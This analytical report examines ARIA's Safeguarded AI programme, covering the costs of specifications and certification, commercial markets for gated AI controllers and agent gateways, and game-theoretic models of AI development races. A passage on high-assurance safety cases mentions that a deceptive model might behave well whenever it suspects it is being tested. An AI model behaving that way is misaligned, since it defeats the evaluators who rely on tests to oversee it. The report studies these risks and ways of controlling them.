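Lahiri's central point is that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or only the numbers that appeared once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A verifier can prove that a program does one or the other, but it cannot determine which one the user meant.

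Experts can miss serious gaps even in a two-line specification. In one of Lahiri's examples, a program has to find the elements that two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and banned repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Automated testing exposed the gap by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

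A specification that only limits how far the grid's frequency may fall has a similar gap. Disconnecting customers reduces consumption and so keeps the frequency up, which means a controller could cut off whole towns and still have a valid certificate. Engineers would have to add a limit on disconnections and then consider what else they had left out.

AI can help people find such gaps. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several programs from one request, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. However, the study used small benchmark problems, and the user still has to know which output is right. Lahiri considers it an open question what a specification of the result would mean for software that reacts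 to outside events.

Ammann notes that the choices about acceptable risk in a specification also need to be legitimate to the people they affect. Reaching agreement on those choices won't be any quicker if proofs become cheaper.

The world model has the same weakness as the specification, because a proof cannot show that its own assumptions are true. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler whose middle stages are verified. Researchers tested it with randomly generated programs and found bugs in an unverified part and in the hardware model. They found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler. CompCert's developers had to model a processor, which engineers design and document. A grid model also has to cover weather and human behaviour, and its builders would have to test it against years of measurements.

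The cost of proving a given statement is therefore falling fast, but there is much weaker evidence that specifications and world models are getting cheaper to build. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, so people will have to examine them more carefully.

### Why ARIA moved £18 million

ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning, mainly to train specialised AI systems to use the programme's modelling and proof tools, but it cancelled this work shortly before applications closed. ARIA explained in November 2025 that Dalrymple had told colleagues he would probably select no team. The last four or five frontier models had each exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the skills he had planned to fund to arrive "by default".

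The money went to the tools instead. According to Ammann, they include a shared store where many AI agents can build models, specifications and proofs at the same time. The store should check each addition without rechecking everything else. Other tools should help people examine specifications by showing them hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Dalrymple also changed his preferred first demonstration to a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. That brought the programme closer to HACMS, which had already shown that verified software could resist attack.

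Later results support Dalrymple's forecast about proofs. Kan and colleagues found that a general programming agent with no special training in theorem proving did better than systems built for that task. But the cancelled branch was also supposed to show that a certified controller could outperform uncertified ones, and better proof-writing doesn't establish that. The decision also makes gated AI more dependent on frontier models, which developers replace every few weeks.

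### How far a certified product falls behind

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models led its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. Suppose every lead lasts exactly seven weeks and a developer starts certifying its model on the day it takes the lead. If certification takes six months, three newer models will have taken the lead by the time the gated product goes on sale, and a fourth will be about two weeks away.

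If the developer certifies one model at a time, the replacement takes another six months, so the first product is a year old when it leaves the market.

| Certification time | Changes of lead before launch | Changes of lead before replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 12 months | 7.4 | 14.9 |

A developer could avoid the second delay by certifying several models at once, but it would pay for each certification, and every product would still be six months old at launch.

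The table overstates the commercial loss in some markets. Two successive leaders may differ very little, and a general index doesn't measure how well a model balances a grid. Fisher and colleagues also think time to market probably matters less in safety-critical industries, but they expect full proofs to remain too expensive for web-based entertainment unless regulators, insurers or liability rules require them.

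Reusing earlier work can shorten the delay more than faster proofs can. Suppose the world model and specification take four of the six months and the proof takes two. If AI cuts the proof to a week but the developer rebuilds everything else, the lead will change 2.6 times before the next product goes on sale. If the developer reuses the world model and specification but the proof still takes two months, the lead will change only 1.2 times. With both improvements, certification takes a week, and the product goes on sale while its AI model still leads. Any time an outside assessor needs would be extra.

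### What each change makes developers redo

Whether developers can reuse their work depends on what has changed since the last certificate.

| Change | World model | Safety specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI model behind a gate on each action | Keep | Keep | Keep the proofs for the checker and backup |
| New AI model with one proof for its whole policy | Keep | Keep | Test the old certificate on the new policy and search again if it fails |
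| New equipment or consumer behaviour | Extend and test | Review for new hazards | Recheck whatever relied on the changed part |
| Looser limit on risk | Keep | Amend | Keep |
| Stricter limit on risk | Keep | Amend | Keep if it already meets the new limit, otherwise search again |

A gate on each action thus largely avoids the delay from model turnover, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the AI system behind it. The developer would still want to measure false rejections again, since a new model may propose different actions. A more capable model may also find harmful actions that the people who wrote the specification didn't think of, so they may need to review it even though neither the grid nor the rules have changed.

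If the proof covers the whole policy, the old certificate may still be useful after the developer retrains the controller. Only one of the three conditions on the barrier certificate described earlier involves the controller: the expected value of B must never rise from one step to the next. The developer can therefore keep B and recheck only that condition. If it holds, the developer does not need to search for a new certificate.

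A small change to a system can require a large change to its proof. The seL4 developers once added a system call that took a day to design and write, and updating the proof took about a week. Another change altered how programs reply to each other's requests. It affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on, and repairing the proofs took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

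Weaker guarantees are easier to keep up to date. Fisher and colleagues describe Facebook's Infer, a tool that looks for two kinds of programming error. It took four hours to analyse all the code in the company's mobile apps but less than ten minutes to check a single change, so programmers could run it before every update.

AI should reduce the cost of repairing proofs, because an agent can try the old proof on the new code and work through the errors. It will do less to reveal when a world model is out of date. If households start buying a new type of battery, engineers may need months of measurements to learn how people use it before they can update the model and ask an AI system for a new proof.

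## Where gated systems can win customers without a law

If the law doesn't require a gate, an operator will pay for a world model, a specification and proofs only if the gate earns back its cost. It can do that by opening markets closed to unassured AI, reducing human supervision, lowering liability or insurance costs, or letting engineers build a faster system. The best measurements are of speed, and they come from conventional software rather than AI.

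### Four ways to recover the cost

Gated AI can most easily win buyers who don't yet use AI, because it only has to beat their existing method rather than an ungated rival. Electricity may be such a market. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains many AI controllers to work together, could coordinate millions of car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries. According to the University of Oxford, grid operators and the firms that pool customers' devices haven't adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. However, that explanation comes from researchers who are developing the guarantees, and operators might still hesitate once they had them.

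*ARIA SAGEflex*, a project page from Oxford's power systems laboratory (PSAL), cites an International Energy Agency estimate that smart flexibility could cut the world's spending on network reinforcement by $270 billion by 2040. But this is the value of flexible demand however operators achieve it, and simple timers and cheaper night-time tariffs could capture part of it without any AI.

A gate can also replace some of the people who approve an AI system's actions. Suppose a supervisor costs £60 an hour and takes two minutes per approval, so that 100 approvals cost £200. If a gate clears 97 of them and the supervisor reviews only the other three, the cost of supervision falls to £6. A company that already lets its AI act unsupervised would save nothing, so the saving depends on how cautious the company was before.

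Line 14 of the Paris Metro is a precedent, although it doesn't involve AI. It has run without drivers since it opened in 1998, and its engineers proved the safety-critical control software correct. The proofs helped make driverless running possible, as did platform doors that keep passengers off the track.

Liability determines how much of the prevented harm counts as a saving for the operator. In the earlier example of a ten-second action, the gate pays only if the operator bears at least 76 per cent of the loss. The same calculation applies to insurance premiums. In the time an ungated system takes to perform a million of those actions, it would cause expected losses of £100,000, while a gated system would produce about £76,000 less value. An insurer that covered all the losses would therefore have to cut the premium for that period by more than £76,000 before the operator gained anything,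 and the operator would still have to recover the cost of building the gate. No insurer appears to have published a discount for formally verified AI, so this example cannot be compared with a measured case.

The evidence for better performance is clearer. Engineers often avoid aggressive optimisations because a subtle mistake could be disastrous, but they can take more risks if a proof will expose the mistake. Amazon reported in 2024 that it had rewritten its code for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature, to suit its own Graviton2 processors, and had proved the new code correct. The number of signatures per second rose by 33 to 94 per cent, depending on key length. Amazon also used Dafny to build and verify a new version of the software that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services, about a billion times a second. The new version went into service in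 2024 and gave customers a threefold improvement in speed.

These programs ran faster because of the optimisation, which the proofs made safe to use. Both had unusually clear specifications, since RSA is a mathematical function and the new authorisation software only had to give the same answers as the old. A grid controller has no such reference to copy, but it might gain by running closer to the grid's limits. Ofgem's decisions on minimum inertia, described earlier, show that a regulator may approve a cheaper safety margin once it has enough evidence about the risk.

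### What ARIA's application projects have shown

ARIA set out to measure these benefits in AI systems. It said in its call for proposals that the application projects would prove that quantitative guarantees could bring the benefits of AI to safety-critical work. Nine teams received funding for projects on subjects including medicine supply, automated driving, business processes and the electricity grid.

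The University of Oxford's grid project, *SAGEflex*, ran from February 2025 to May 2026. Its page lists three objectives: a set of test problems of increasing difficulty, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension of that platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. The two main outputs it reports are a training method and a way for data centres to help stabilise the grid, neither of which is a gatekeeper.

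The training method is the closer of the two. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) give each device its own neural network, which makes decisions from local measurements without communicating with the others. They use a model of power-flow physics to train the networks to stay within the local grid's limits. A gatekeeper would use a similar model to check the networks' decisions rather than to train the networks.

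The other output uses AI to vary the power limits of a data centre's processors from moment to moment, so that the data centre can use less electricity when the grid's frequency drops. Oxford University Innovation's *GridFlexDC* offers technology of this kind for licensing, though it doesn't mention SAGEflex. It advertises income from the frequency service, 0.7 per cent longer processor life and 0.3 per cent more computation per watt, with a computing delay of only 0.08 per cent. A data centre could buy the technology for these benefits, even without proof of safety.

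Researchers outside the programme have come closer to a gated grid controller. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) control soft open points, electronic devices that move power between parts of a local network. Their system adjusts every proposed action to fit the device's physical limits, while a learned component discourages other violations. They report better results than conventional and safety-focused reinforcement learning, and describe the system as highly competitive with optimal power flow, the standard way to calculate the best settings. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a grid operator would gain by switching.

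The supply-chain project, led by the start-up HASH, concentrated on finding customers. HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified the most promising uses of gated AI. ARIA reports that the company is working with industrial partners to build and test products, and HASH describes its work as piloting. HASH can't determine from the interviews how much buyers will pay, though it may have learned what they want.

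No published result from these projects shows a verified AI controller beating an unverified one in production. ARIA had said success would depend on showing that its gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain. It then cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, but let the existing projects finish. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann still lists deployed systems with quantitative guarantees among the things the programme hopes to produce.

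ARIA had planned to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case customers might have needed to go through a gatekeeper to get the most capable systems. ARIA made the change because it now regards that hypothesis as false. If anyone can buy a powerful ungated model, a gated product has to attract customers on its own merits.

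AI developers may be better customers for the tools. In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple suggested that they could train new models on tasks such as verifying a firewall. A proof has to cover every case, so cheating is much harder than when a model only has to pass a set of tests. This would create demand for proof software, but developers could train a model this way and still sell it without a gate.

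### Why buyers may underpay for safety

A gated product that is worth its price may not sell if buyers can't distinguish it from an imitation. Suppose a controller does £1 million worth of work for its buyer but causes £200,000 in expected accident costs, so it's worth £800,000. A gated version causes no accidents but does slightly less work, so it's worth £950,000, and it costs the manufacturer £100,000 more to make. If buyers could see the difference, the manufacturer would earn £50,000 more from each gated controller than from an ungated one.

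If buyers can't see the gate, and believe that only one in five manufacturers who claim to use one is telling the truth, they will pay at most £830,000. An honest manufacturer keeps £730,000 of that after paying for the gate, while a dishonest one keeps all £830,000. Honest manufacturers would do better to drop the gate, and once they do, buyers will pay only £800,000. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

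A proof certificate could solve this problem by acting as a signal, which in economics means something a good seller can provide and a bad one can't. The buyer runs the checker, and a manufacturer whose controller doesn't meet the specification has no valid certificate. The price of the gated controller can then rise towards £950,000.

Ammann points out that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it. Buyers need good reason to believe that the certificate describes the controller on sale. The manufacturer may also want to keep its design secret, so Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing why. Buyers would also have to understand the specification. If one manufacturer proves that blackouts will occur less than once in a thousand years and another proves a looser limit under a more realistic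 model, it's hard to say which controller is safer.

Even a perfect signal would not make buyers bear the cost of external harm, the damage that falls on other people. If buyers bore only a tenth of the accident costs, the ungated controller would be worth £980,000 to them, more than the gated one, so they would choose it even if they fully believed the certificate.

### What commercial gateways check

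Companies already sell software that blocks AI agents' actions, but its checks are much weaker than a gatekeeper's. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* (2026) describes a gateway sold by FIOR, a British firm founded in 2025. FIOR gives each agent a cryptographic identity tied to the hardware it runs on. The gateway checks each action the agent requests against the customer's policy and its lists of approved models and tools. It can apply more than 45 kinds of constraint, such as limits on when an agent may act, how often, and on which network. FIOR says it has made its first commercial deployments.

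This kind of gate checks who is acting and whether they have permission. Suppose a grid operator allows an agent to send instructions to batteries. The gate would stop an unknown agent, or a known one that sent too many instructions in an hour. But it would probably let the authorised agent drain the batteries just before a power station failed, because predicting the effect on the grid's frequency requires a world model, which the gate lacks.

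But doing without a world model makes the gateway easier to sell. The same product can control agents that handle email, payments or databases, and a customer only has to decide what each agent may do. This may be enough for many companies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has recommended several of the controls that FIOR offers, including a separate identity for each agent and permissions limited to what its task requires.

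FIOR sought an independent assessment to give buyers an objective basis for judging its product. NCC Group, a security company, examined 72 claims and found none unmet, although it doubted that FIOR had shown the product to be accessible to people with disabilities. The process took less than six months. Biometric Update explains that such an assessment tests whether a product can protect itself, not whether it stops every kind of malicious agent behaviour. FIOR's assessment applies only to version 26.2, so later releases will need a new one.

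The assessment report also documents connections from the gateway to a control system hosted by FIOR, but doesn't specify what data they carry. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's organisation, and without the report a buyer would have only the company's word for that. The assessment therefore helps a buyer judge the gateway's security, but it gives almost no information about the consequences of the actions the gateway allows.

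Gateways like this could make formal verification harder to sell, because customers may feel they already have enough protection. But they could also make it easier to introduce, because a customer with a gateway has already accepted that its agents' actions can be blocked, and could add a proof checker at the same point for a few dangerous actions.

### How small the niche might be

Some critics think formal gates will never spread far beyond a few technical fields. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their theory, objects that its supporters use closed, well-understood domains, which exclude natural language, to show that the method is feasible, but use the dangers of powerful general-purpose AI to show that it's needed. If he is right, most of the systems that people can verify are not the ones that cause the greatest concern.

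Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can build a world model that is both reliable and useful. For example, a grid model that allowed for every household switching on every appliance at once would never underestimate demand, but the gatekeeper would have to reject almost every plan. He supports monitoring AI systems while they run and using formal tools alongside other methods, but he wants to see a working demonstration before he accepts the larger claims.

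Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection about the physical world. He argues that we should not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting whether a sequence is dangerous could require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

Ammann replies that a useful guarantee doesn't need an exact prediction. A model can establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without calculating what it will be. She suggests that scientists could rule out infection by a virus by checking whether any of its proteins would interact with the proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus enter. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the larger defence system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities. Steve Omohundro, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes an easier check, in which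 a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would make only those.

Ammann accepts much of the point about closed domains. She thinks formal gates are unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends them for fields with a solid scientific basis and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids, supply chains and some research processes. She argues that each product might be narrow, but developers could use the same workflow to make many products that together cover a wide range of activities.

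Her reply answers the claim that proofs about the real world are worthless, but not most of the commercial objection. Reusing the workflow would make the tenth product cheaper than the first, yet each new field would still need its own world model and specification, and AI has reduced the cost of these parts least. The Iris results support Ammann's prediction that AI would soon help with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration has not been met, at least for an AI controller in production. Software security is the field where gated systems are most likely to grow beyond a narrow niche, because engineers design the environment themselves and nearly every industry uses software.

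AI developers face a harder problem than the makers of grid controllers. To justify using a very powerful model, a developer would need a high-assurance safety case, which is a structured, auditable argument that the risk of catastrophe is extremely low. The developer would have to show that hostile governments couldn't steal the model and that the model wasn't concealing harmful aims. Existing tests can't easily rule out deception, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. Suppose the acceptable risk is one in 1,000 and the best available evidence lowers the estimated risk to one in 50. The developer would still need enough evidence to lower that estimate another twentyfold.

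A developer that couldn't make this case would have to stop, perhaps for years, while its competitors continued. Even one that cared a great deal about safety might refuse, arguing that stopping would leave the most powerful AI to less careful companies. The leaders of every company can believe they are more careful than their rivals. Developers are therefore unlikely to adopt such a standard voluntarily, especially if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Agreement between companies or government action could change that.

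A gatekeeper avoids part of the problem, because its checks on the model's output don't depend on the model's motives. But it protects only against actions that pass through it. The developer would still have to prevent theft of the model, and its own staff would probably want to use the model for work that no one can fully specify, such as research.

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed or restricted releases in 2026, but no public source isolates the effect on their customers. We can't infer it from total revenue, because demand for AI was changing for many other reasons, and customers who found one company's model restricted may have found the other's restricted too. A good estimate would need to compare customers who wanted the missing features with similar customers who didn't, before and after each decision. Even then, it would measure the effect of waiting or losing features, while a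 formal gate causes a different mix of delays and false rejections.

### Which sectors are likely to adopt a gate

Operators are most likely to adopt a gate voluntarily where they face little pressure to act fast and bear most of the harm themselves. Engineers must also be able to specify that harm. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements of adoption.

| Sector | Pressure to act fast | Share of harm the operator bears | Can engineers specify the harm? | Voluntary gate |
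|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography and access control | High, but the proof comes before launch | Moderate to large | Yes | Already in use for conventional software |
| Medicine supply planning | Low | Large for spoiled stock, small for patients' health | Mostly | Likely |
| A company's own software agents | Moderate | Large | Partly | Permission checks likely, proofs for a few actions |
| Grid balancing | Moderate | Small unless regulation increases it | Mostly | Possible |
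| Share trading | Very high | Large for its own losses, small for market disruption | Partly | Only very fast checks |
| DNA synthesis | Low | Small | Yes, with an approved list | Unlikely |
| General chatbots | Moderate | Small | No | Unlikely |
| Development of the most powerful AI | Very high | Small | No | Unlikely |

Medicine supply is the most promising new market in the table. Ink & Switch, a research laboratory, cites estimates that Europe wastes €4 billion worth of vaccines a year through failures in refrigerated transport and storage. It also cites an estimate that the pharmaceutical industry worldwide loses more than $35 billion a year when products get too warm or too cold. Companies bear much of this loss. They also plan production and shipments over hours or days, so a gatekeeper would have time to search for proofs. But patients bear the harm if a medicine runs out, and a company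 might leave shortages out of its specification if they cost it little.

Whether a grid operator would buy a gated system for balancing without a law is harder to judge, because a blackout harms customers far more than it directly harms the operator. NESO's interest in a gate therefore depends heavily on what Ofgem expects of NESO.

DNA synthesis is the clearest example of how the market can fail. Checking an order against an approved list would be quick and technically feasible, since it would need no model of the human body. But a manufacturer would lose sales whenever a customer wanted a harmless sequence that wasn't on the list, while almost all the harm from an engineered epidemic would fall on people who had never bought anything from the manufacturer.

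## When rivals would both choose gated AI: ARIA's game model

A developer that would fall behind while waiting for a proof might still accept a gate if its rivals did too. ARIA's programme originally relied on this possibility. An appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) models it as a game between two companies or countries racing to develop very powerful AI. Each player chooses once between "safe design", which corresponds to gated AI, and "mainstream" AI, which is ungated. Ammann's 2026 thesis leaves the game out, but the game's numbers still show how good gated AI would have to be for rivals to choose it without a law requiring it.

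Whether rivals would both choose gated AI depends on which kind of game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would be better off if both cooperated. In a stag hunt, each player does best by making the same choice as the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, where neither player would gain by changing its choice alone. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that builds them alone can take something from its rival. Given a few assumptions, using them is a stag hunt when each side expects the other to retaliate.

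### The four payoffs

ARIA scores every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. An accident gives both players 0, whoever caused it. A player scores 1 by winning the race with ungated AI that turns out to be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intended. The other assumptions are:

- Ungated AI causes an accident with probability 50 per cent, and gated AI with probability 0.6 per cent.
- Two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A gated player facing an ungated one wins only 5 per cent of the time.
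- A player who loses to aligned ungated AI keeps 10 per cent of the winner's value.
- Gated AI delivers a fraction a of the value of ungated AI, and a player who loses to gated AI keeps 99 per cent of what the winner gets.

ARIA works through one point in detail, which it labels "Reality after a successful programme". There a is about 0.663, and the expected payoffs are:

- both gated: 0.994 × 0.663 × 0.995 = 0.66, where 0.995 is the average of the winner's full share and the loser's 99 per cent
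- ungated against a gated rival: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 = 0.51
- both ungated: 0.5 × (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.28
- gated against an ungated rival: 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 = 0.08

| Player's own choice | Rival is gated | Rival is ungated |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Ungated | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The game is a stag hunt. If its rival is gated, a player gets 0.66 by staying gated and 0.51 by removing the gate, because removing it wins the race but leads to an accident half the time. If its rival is ungated, the player gets 0.08 by staying gated and 0.28 by removing the gate.

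A player who chooses the gate gains about 0.15 if the rival also chooses it and loses about 0.19 if the rival doesn't. Choosing the gate therefore makes sense only if the player is at least 57 per cent sure that the rival will choose it too.

Making gated AI more valuable would not remove the bad equilibrium, because a lone gated player wins only 5 per cent of races. Even if a were 1, so that gating did not reduce the AI's value, that player would get less than 0.10, compared with 0.28 for joining the race. At ARIA's value of a, it would have to win 37 per cent of races before the gate was worth choosing against an ungated rival. The delays described earlier therefore matter more to a developer acting alone than the value of the finished product.

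### How long the players would have to hold back

ARIA doesn't expect players to restrict themselves to gated AI forever. They would do so for T years, while they used it to make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI. During those years gated AI delivers an interim value share a₀ of what ungated AI would have delivered, and afterwards the players get the full value. The fraction of value they retain overall is

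a = a₀(1 − gᵀ) + gᵀ

where g = 1/1.0533 is the weight that players give to next year's value relative to this year's. The 5.33 per cent was the US federal funds rate when ARIA wrote the thesis. ARIA chose it to represent the time preference of large-scale capital.

After ten years gᵀ is 0.595, so nearly 60 per cent of discounted value comes after the period of restraint. ARIA's interim value share of 16.9 per cent adds about 0.07, which makes a 0.663. The chart description in the accessible edition of Dalrymple's thesis gives this share as 20 per cent, which raises a to 0.676 but doesn't change the type of game.

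ARIA doesn't state the thresholds as formulas, but they follow from its assumptions. Two gated players each get 0.989a, and a player who defects from a gated rival gets 0.475 + 0.049a, so mutual restraint is stable when a is at least about 0.505. If T is less than about 13 years, gᵀ alone exceeds 0.505, so restraint is stable even if gated AI earns nothing in the meantime. If a is below about 0.278, both players prefer racing each other to mutual restraint, which ARIA calls deadlock. If a is between the two thresholds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

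The programme aimed to change how players saw their position. The chart shows them expecting, at the time, 30 years of research and an interim value share of 3 per cent. Dalrymple hoped a successful programme would shift those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. He gave the general conditions for cooperation as less than 15 years and more than 5 per cent.

| Point | Years | Interim value share | a | Game |
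|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt |
| Limits of Dalrymple's general conditions | 15 | 5% | 0.49 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The last row shows that Dalrymple's conditions are slightly too generous. With an interim value share of 5 per cent, players could hold back for just over 14 years. For them to hold back for 15 years, gated AI would have to deliver a share of nearly 9 per cent.

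The discount rate matters more than either of these small differences. If players discount the future at more than about 9.5 per cent a year, ARIA's example becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 per cent, a rate that investors in a risky technology company might well demand, the value of *a* falls to 0.37. A government that gives more weight to the distant future could therefore judge the game to be a stag hunt while the companies it regulates face a prisoner's dilemma.

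### How dangerous ungated AI has to be

ARIA assumed the 50 per cent accident risk rather than estimating it. It describes the figure as "minimally confident" because 50 per cent is midway between certainty that an accident will happen and certainty that it won't. With T at ten years and a₀ at 16.9 per cent, the game is a stag hunt if the risk is above about 34 per cent and a prisoner's dilemma if it is lower.

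At a risk of 10 per cent, a player whose rival is gated gets 0.89 by defecting and 0.66 by staying gated. If neither is gated, each gets 0.50. Both would still prefer mutual restraint to having no gates, but neither can rely on the other's self-interest to maintain it. Restraint is stable at this risk only if a reaches 0.91, which after ten years means an interim value share of about 78 per cent.

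This table gives the interim value share that makes mutual restraint stable for different risks and waiting times.

| Years of restraint | Accident risk 50% | Accident risk 25% | Accident risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| 10 | 0% | 40% | 78% |
| 15 | 9% | 55% | 83% |
| 20 | 23% | 63% | 86% |

At 50 per cent risk, rivals would both choose almost any gated AI if the wait is short, but at 10 per cent it has to be nearly as useful as ungated AI from the start. The commercial evidence described earlier doesn't supply an interim value share for AI this powerful, so nobody can yet say which column's requirements gated AI could meet.

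ARIA also plotted how the game changes with the accident risk at a discount rate of 1 per cent, which it regarded as suitable for the distant future. At that rate, the stag hunt begins at a risk of about 9 per cent. The conflict disappears at a risk of about 90 per cent, because ungated AI is so dangerous that a player would choose the gate even against an ungated rival. At the usual discount rate of 5.33 per cent, the conflict doesn't disappear until the risk reaches about 93 per cent.

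For both players to choose gated AI, both must also believe the risk is high. Suppose one thinks a race between them has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and the other thinks the chance is 10 per cent. By the sceptic's figures, ungated AI is better whatever the rival does. The worried player can foresee this, and by its own figures it then gets 0.08 with the gate and 0.28 without, so it removes the gate too, despite the risk it sees.

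The players disagree about the risk from ungated AI, so a proof certificate, which limits the risk from gated AI, doesn't settle their disagreement. The exact reliability of the gate hardly affects the game. If the risk from ungated AI were 50 per cent, mutual restraint would remain stable even if gated AI caused an accident 24 per cent of the time. Better evidence about the danger of ungated AI would therefore do more to encourage cooperation than a tighter bound on the risk from gated AI.

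### Adding a regulator to the game

ARIA's game has no government. The following extension, which isn't part of ARIA's thesis, adds a regulator who penalises any player that chooses ungated AI. The extension uses the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that a violator incurs it. It is measured on the same scale as the payoffs, where winning the race with aligned ungated AI is worth 1.

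A small penalty may be enough to make mutual restraint stable, but the players could still race if neither trusts the other. A larger penalty makes gated AI the best choice whatever the rival does, so they no longer need to trust each other. In ARIA's example, this larger penalty is 0.455(1 − p) − 0.033, where p is the accident risk.

| Accident risk of ungated AI | Penalty that makes mutual restraint stable | Penalty that makes gated AI best whatever the rival does |
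|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.195 |
| 25% | 0.089 | 0.308 |
| 10% | 0.232 | 0.377 |

An expected penalty of about 0.20 is enough at 50 per cent risk, and about 0.38 at 10 per cent. If winning were worth £1 trillion, these penalties would be roughly £200 billion and £380 billion. Regulators need the heaviest penalties when players think the danger is small, which is also when a government would find them hardest to justify.

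If the regulator catches only half of all violators, the actual penalty has to be twice as large. The regulator may also be unable to collect a fine, because after an accident there is nothing left to take, and a player who lost the race has only 0.10. If the regulator can take no more than a player has, the fine has to remove 68 per cent of the winner's value at 50 per cent risk and 74 per cent at 10 per cent risk. A rule that stops ungated AI from operating would avoid the need to collect a fine afterwards.

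The type of game also determines whether a regulator needs to reach both players. At 50 per cent risk, where the game is a stag hunt, a penalty of 0.20 on one player makes that player choose the gate. The other then prefers the gate too, because it gets 0.66 with the gate and 0.51 without it. At 10 per cent risk, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the unregulated player skips the gate and gets 0.89, while the regulated player uses it and gets 0.12. A state's ability to penalise a foreign player therefore matters much less in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

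If the players disagree about the risk, the regulator only has to penalise the sceptic. A penalty of 0.38 would persuade the sceptic to use a gate, and the worried player, who held back only to avoid using one alone, would then do the same.

### What ARIA assumes about winners and losers

The stag hunt depends heavily on assuming that a gated winner shares the benefits. ARIA justifies the 99 per cent by defining safe design as multilateral, meaning that several parties develop it and benefit from it together. But a company could pass every gatekeeper check and still keep all the profit.

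If the loser kept only 10 per cent after a gated win, as it does after an ungated one, mutual restraint would be worth 0.36 and defection 0.48, so the players would be in a prisoner's dilemma even at 50 per cent risk. In ARIA's example, restraint is stable only if the loser keeps at least 49 per cent after a gated win. The players would therefore need an agreement to share benefits as well as a technical standard.

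By contrast, ARIA's low score for losing makes cooperation look harder. Losing to a safe rival scores 0.10, on a scale where an accident scores 0 and victory scores 1, so it is almost as bad as a catastrophe. That might be true for a government that fears permanent domination by an enemy, but it seems too pessimistic for a company whose shareholders and staff would live in a world its rival had made richer. If the loser kept half the value, a player would need to be only 41 per cent sure of the rival's restraint, and the penalty needed to make the gate the best choice in every case would fall from about 0.20 to 0.10.

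ARIA's model assumes that an accident ruins both players, so it applies only to extremely powerful AI. If a battery company's ungated software causes a local blackout, its competitors carry on and may gain customers. For such products, the simple account of when a gate pays is a better guide than ARIA's game.

### Partial safety and larger numbers of players

ARIA's players choose between two fixed technologies. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), any number of teams can compete, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. Capability is random, between 0 and μ, so cutting safety helps most when μ is small.

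The teams also differ from ARIA's players in how much they mind losing. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity (e). It is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. ARIA's assumption that the loser keeps 10 per cent corresponds to an enmity of 0.9.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

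If μ and e are both 1 and capabilities are unknown, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If every team knows every capability, the figures are 67 and 83 per cent. With two teams, halving enmity (e) lowers the risk from 50 per cent to zero when capabilities are unknown, and from 67 to 42 per cent when every team knows them.

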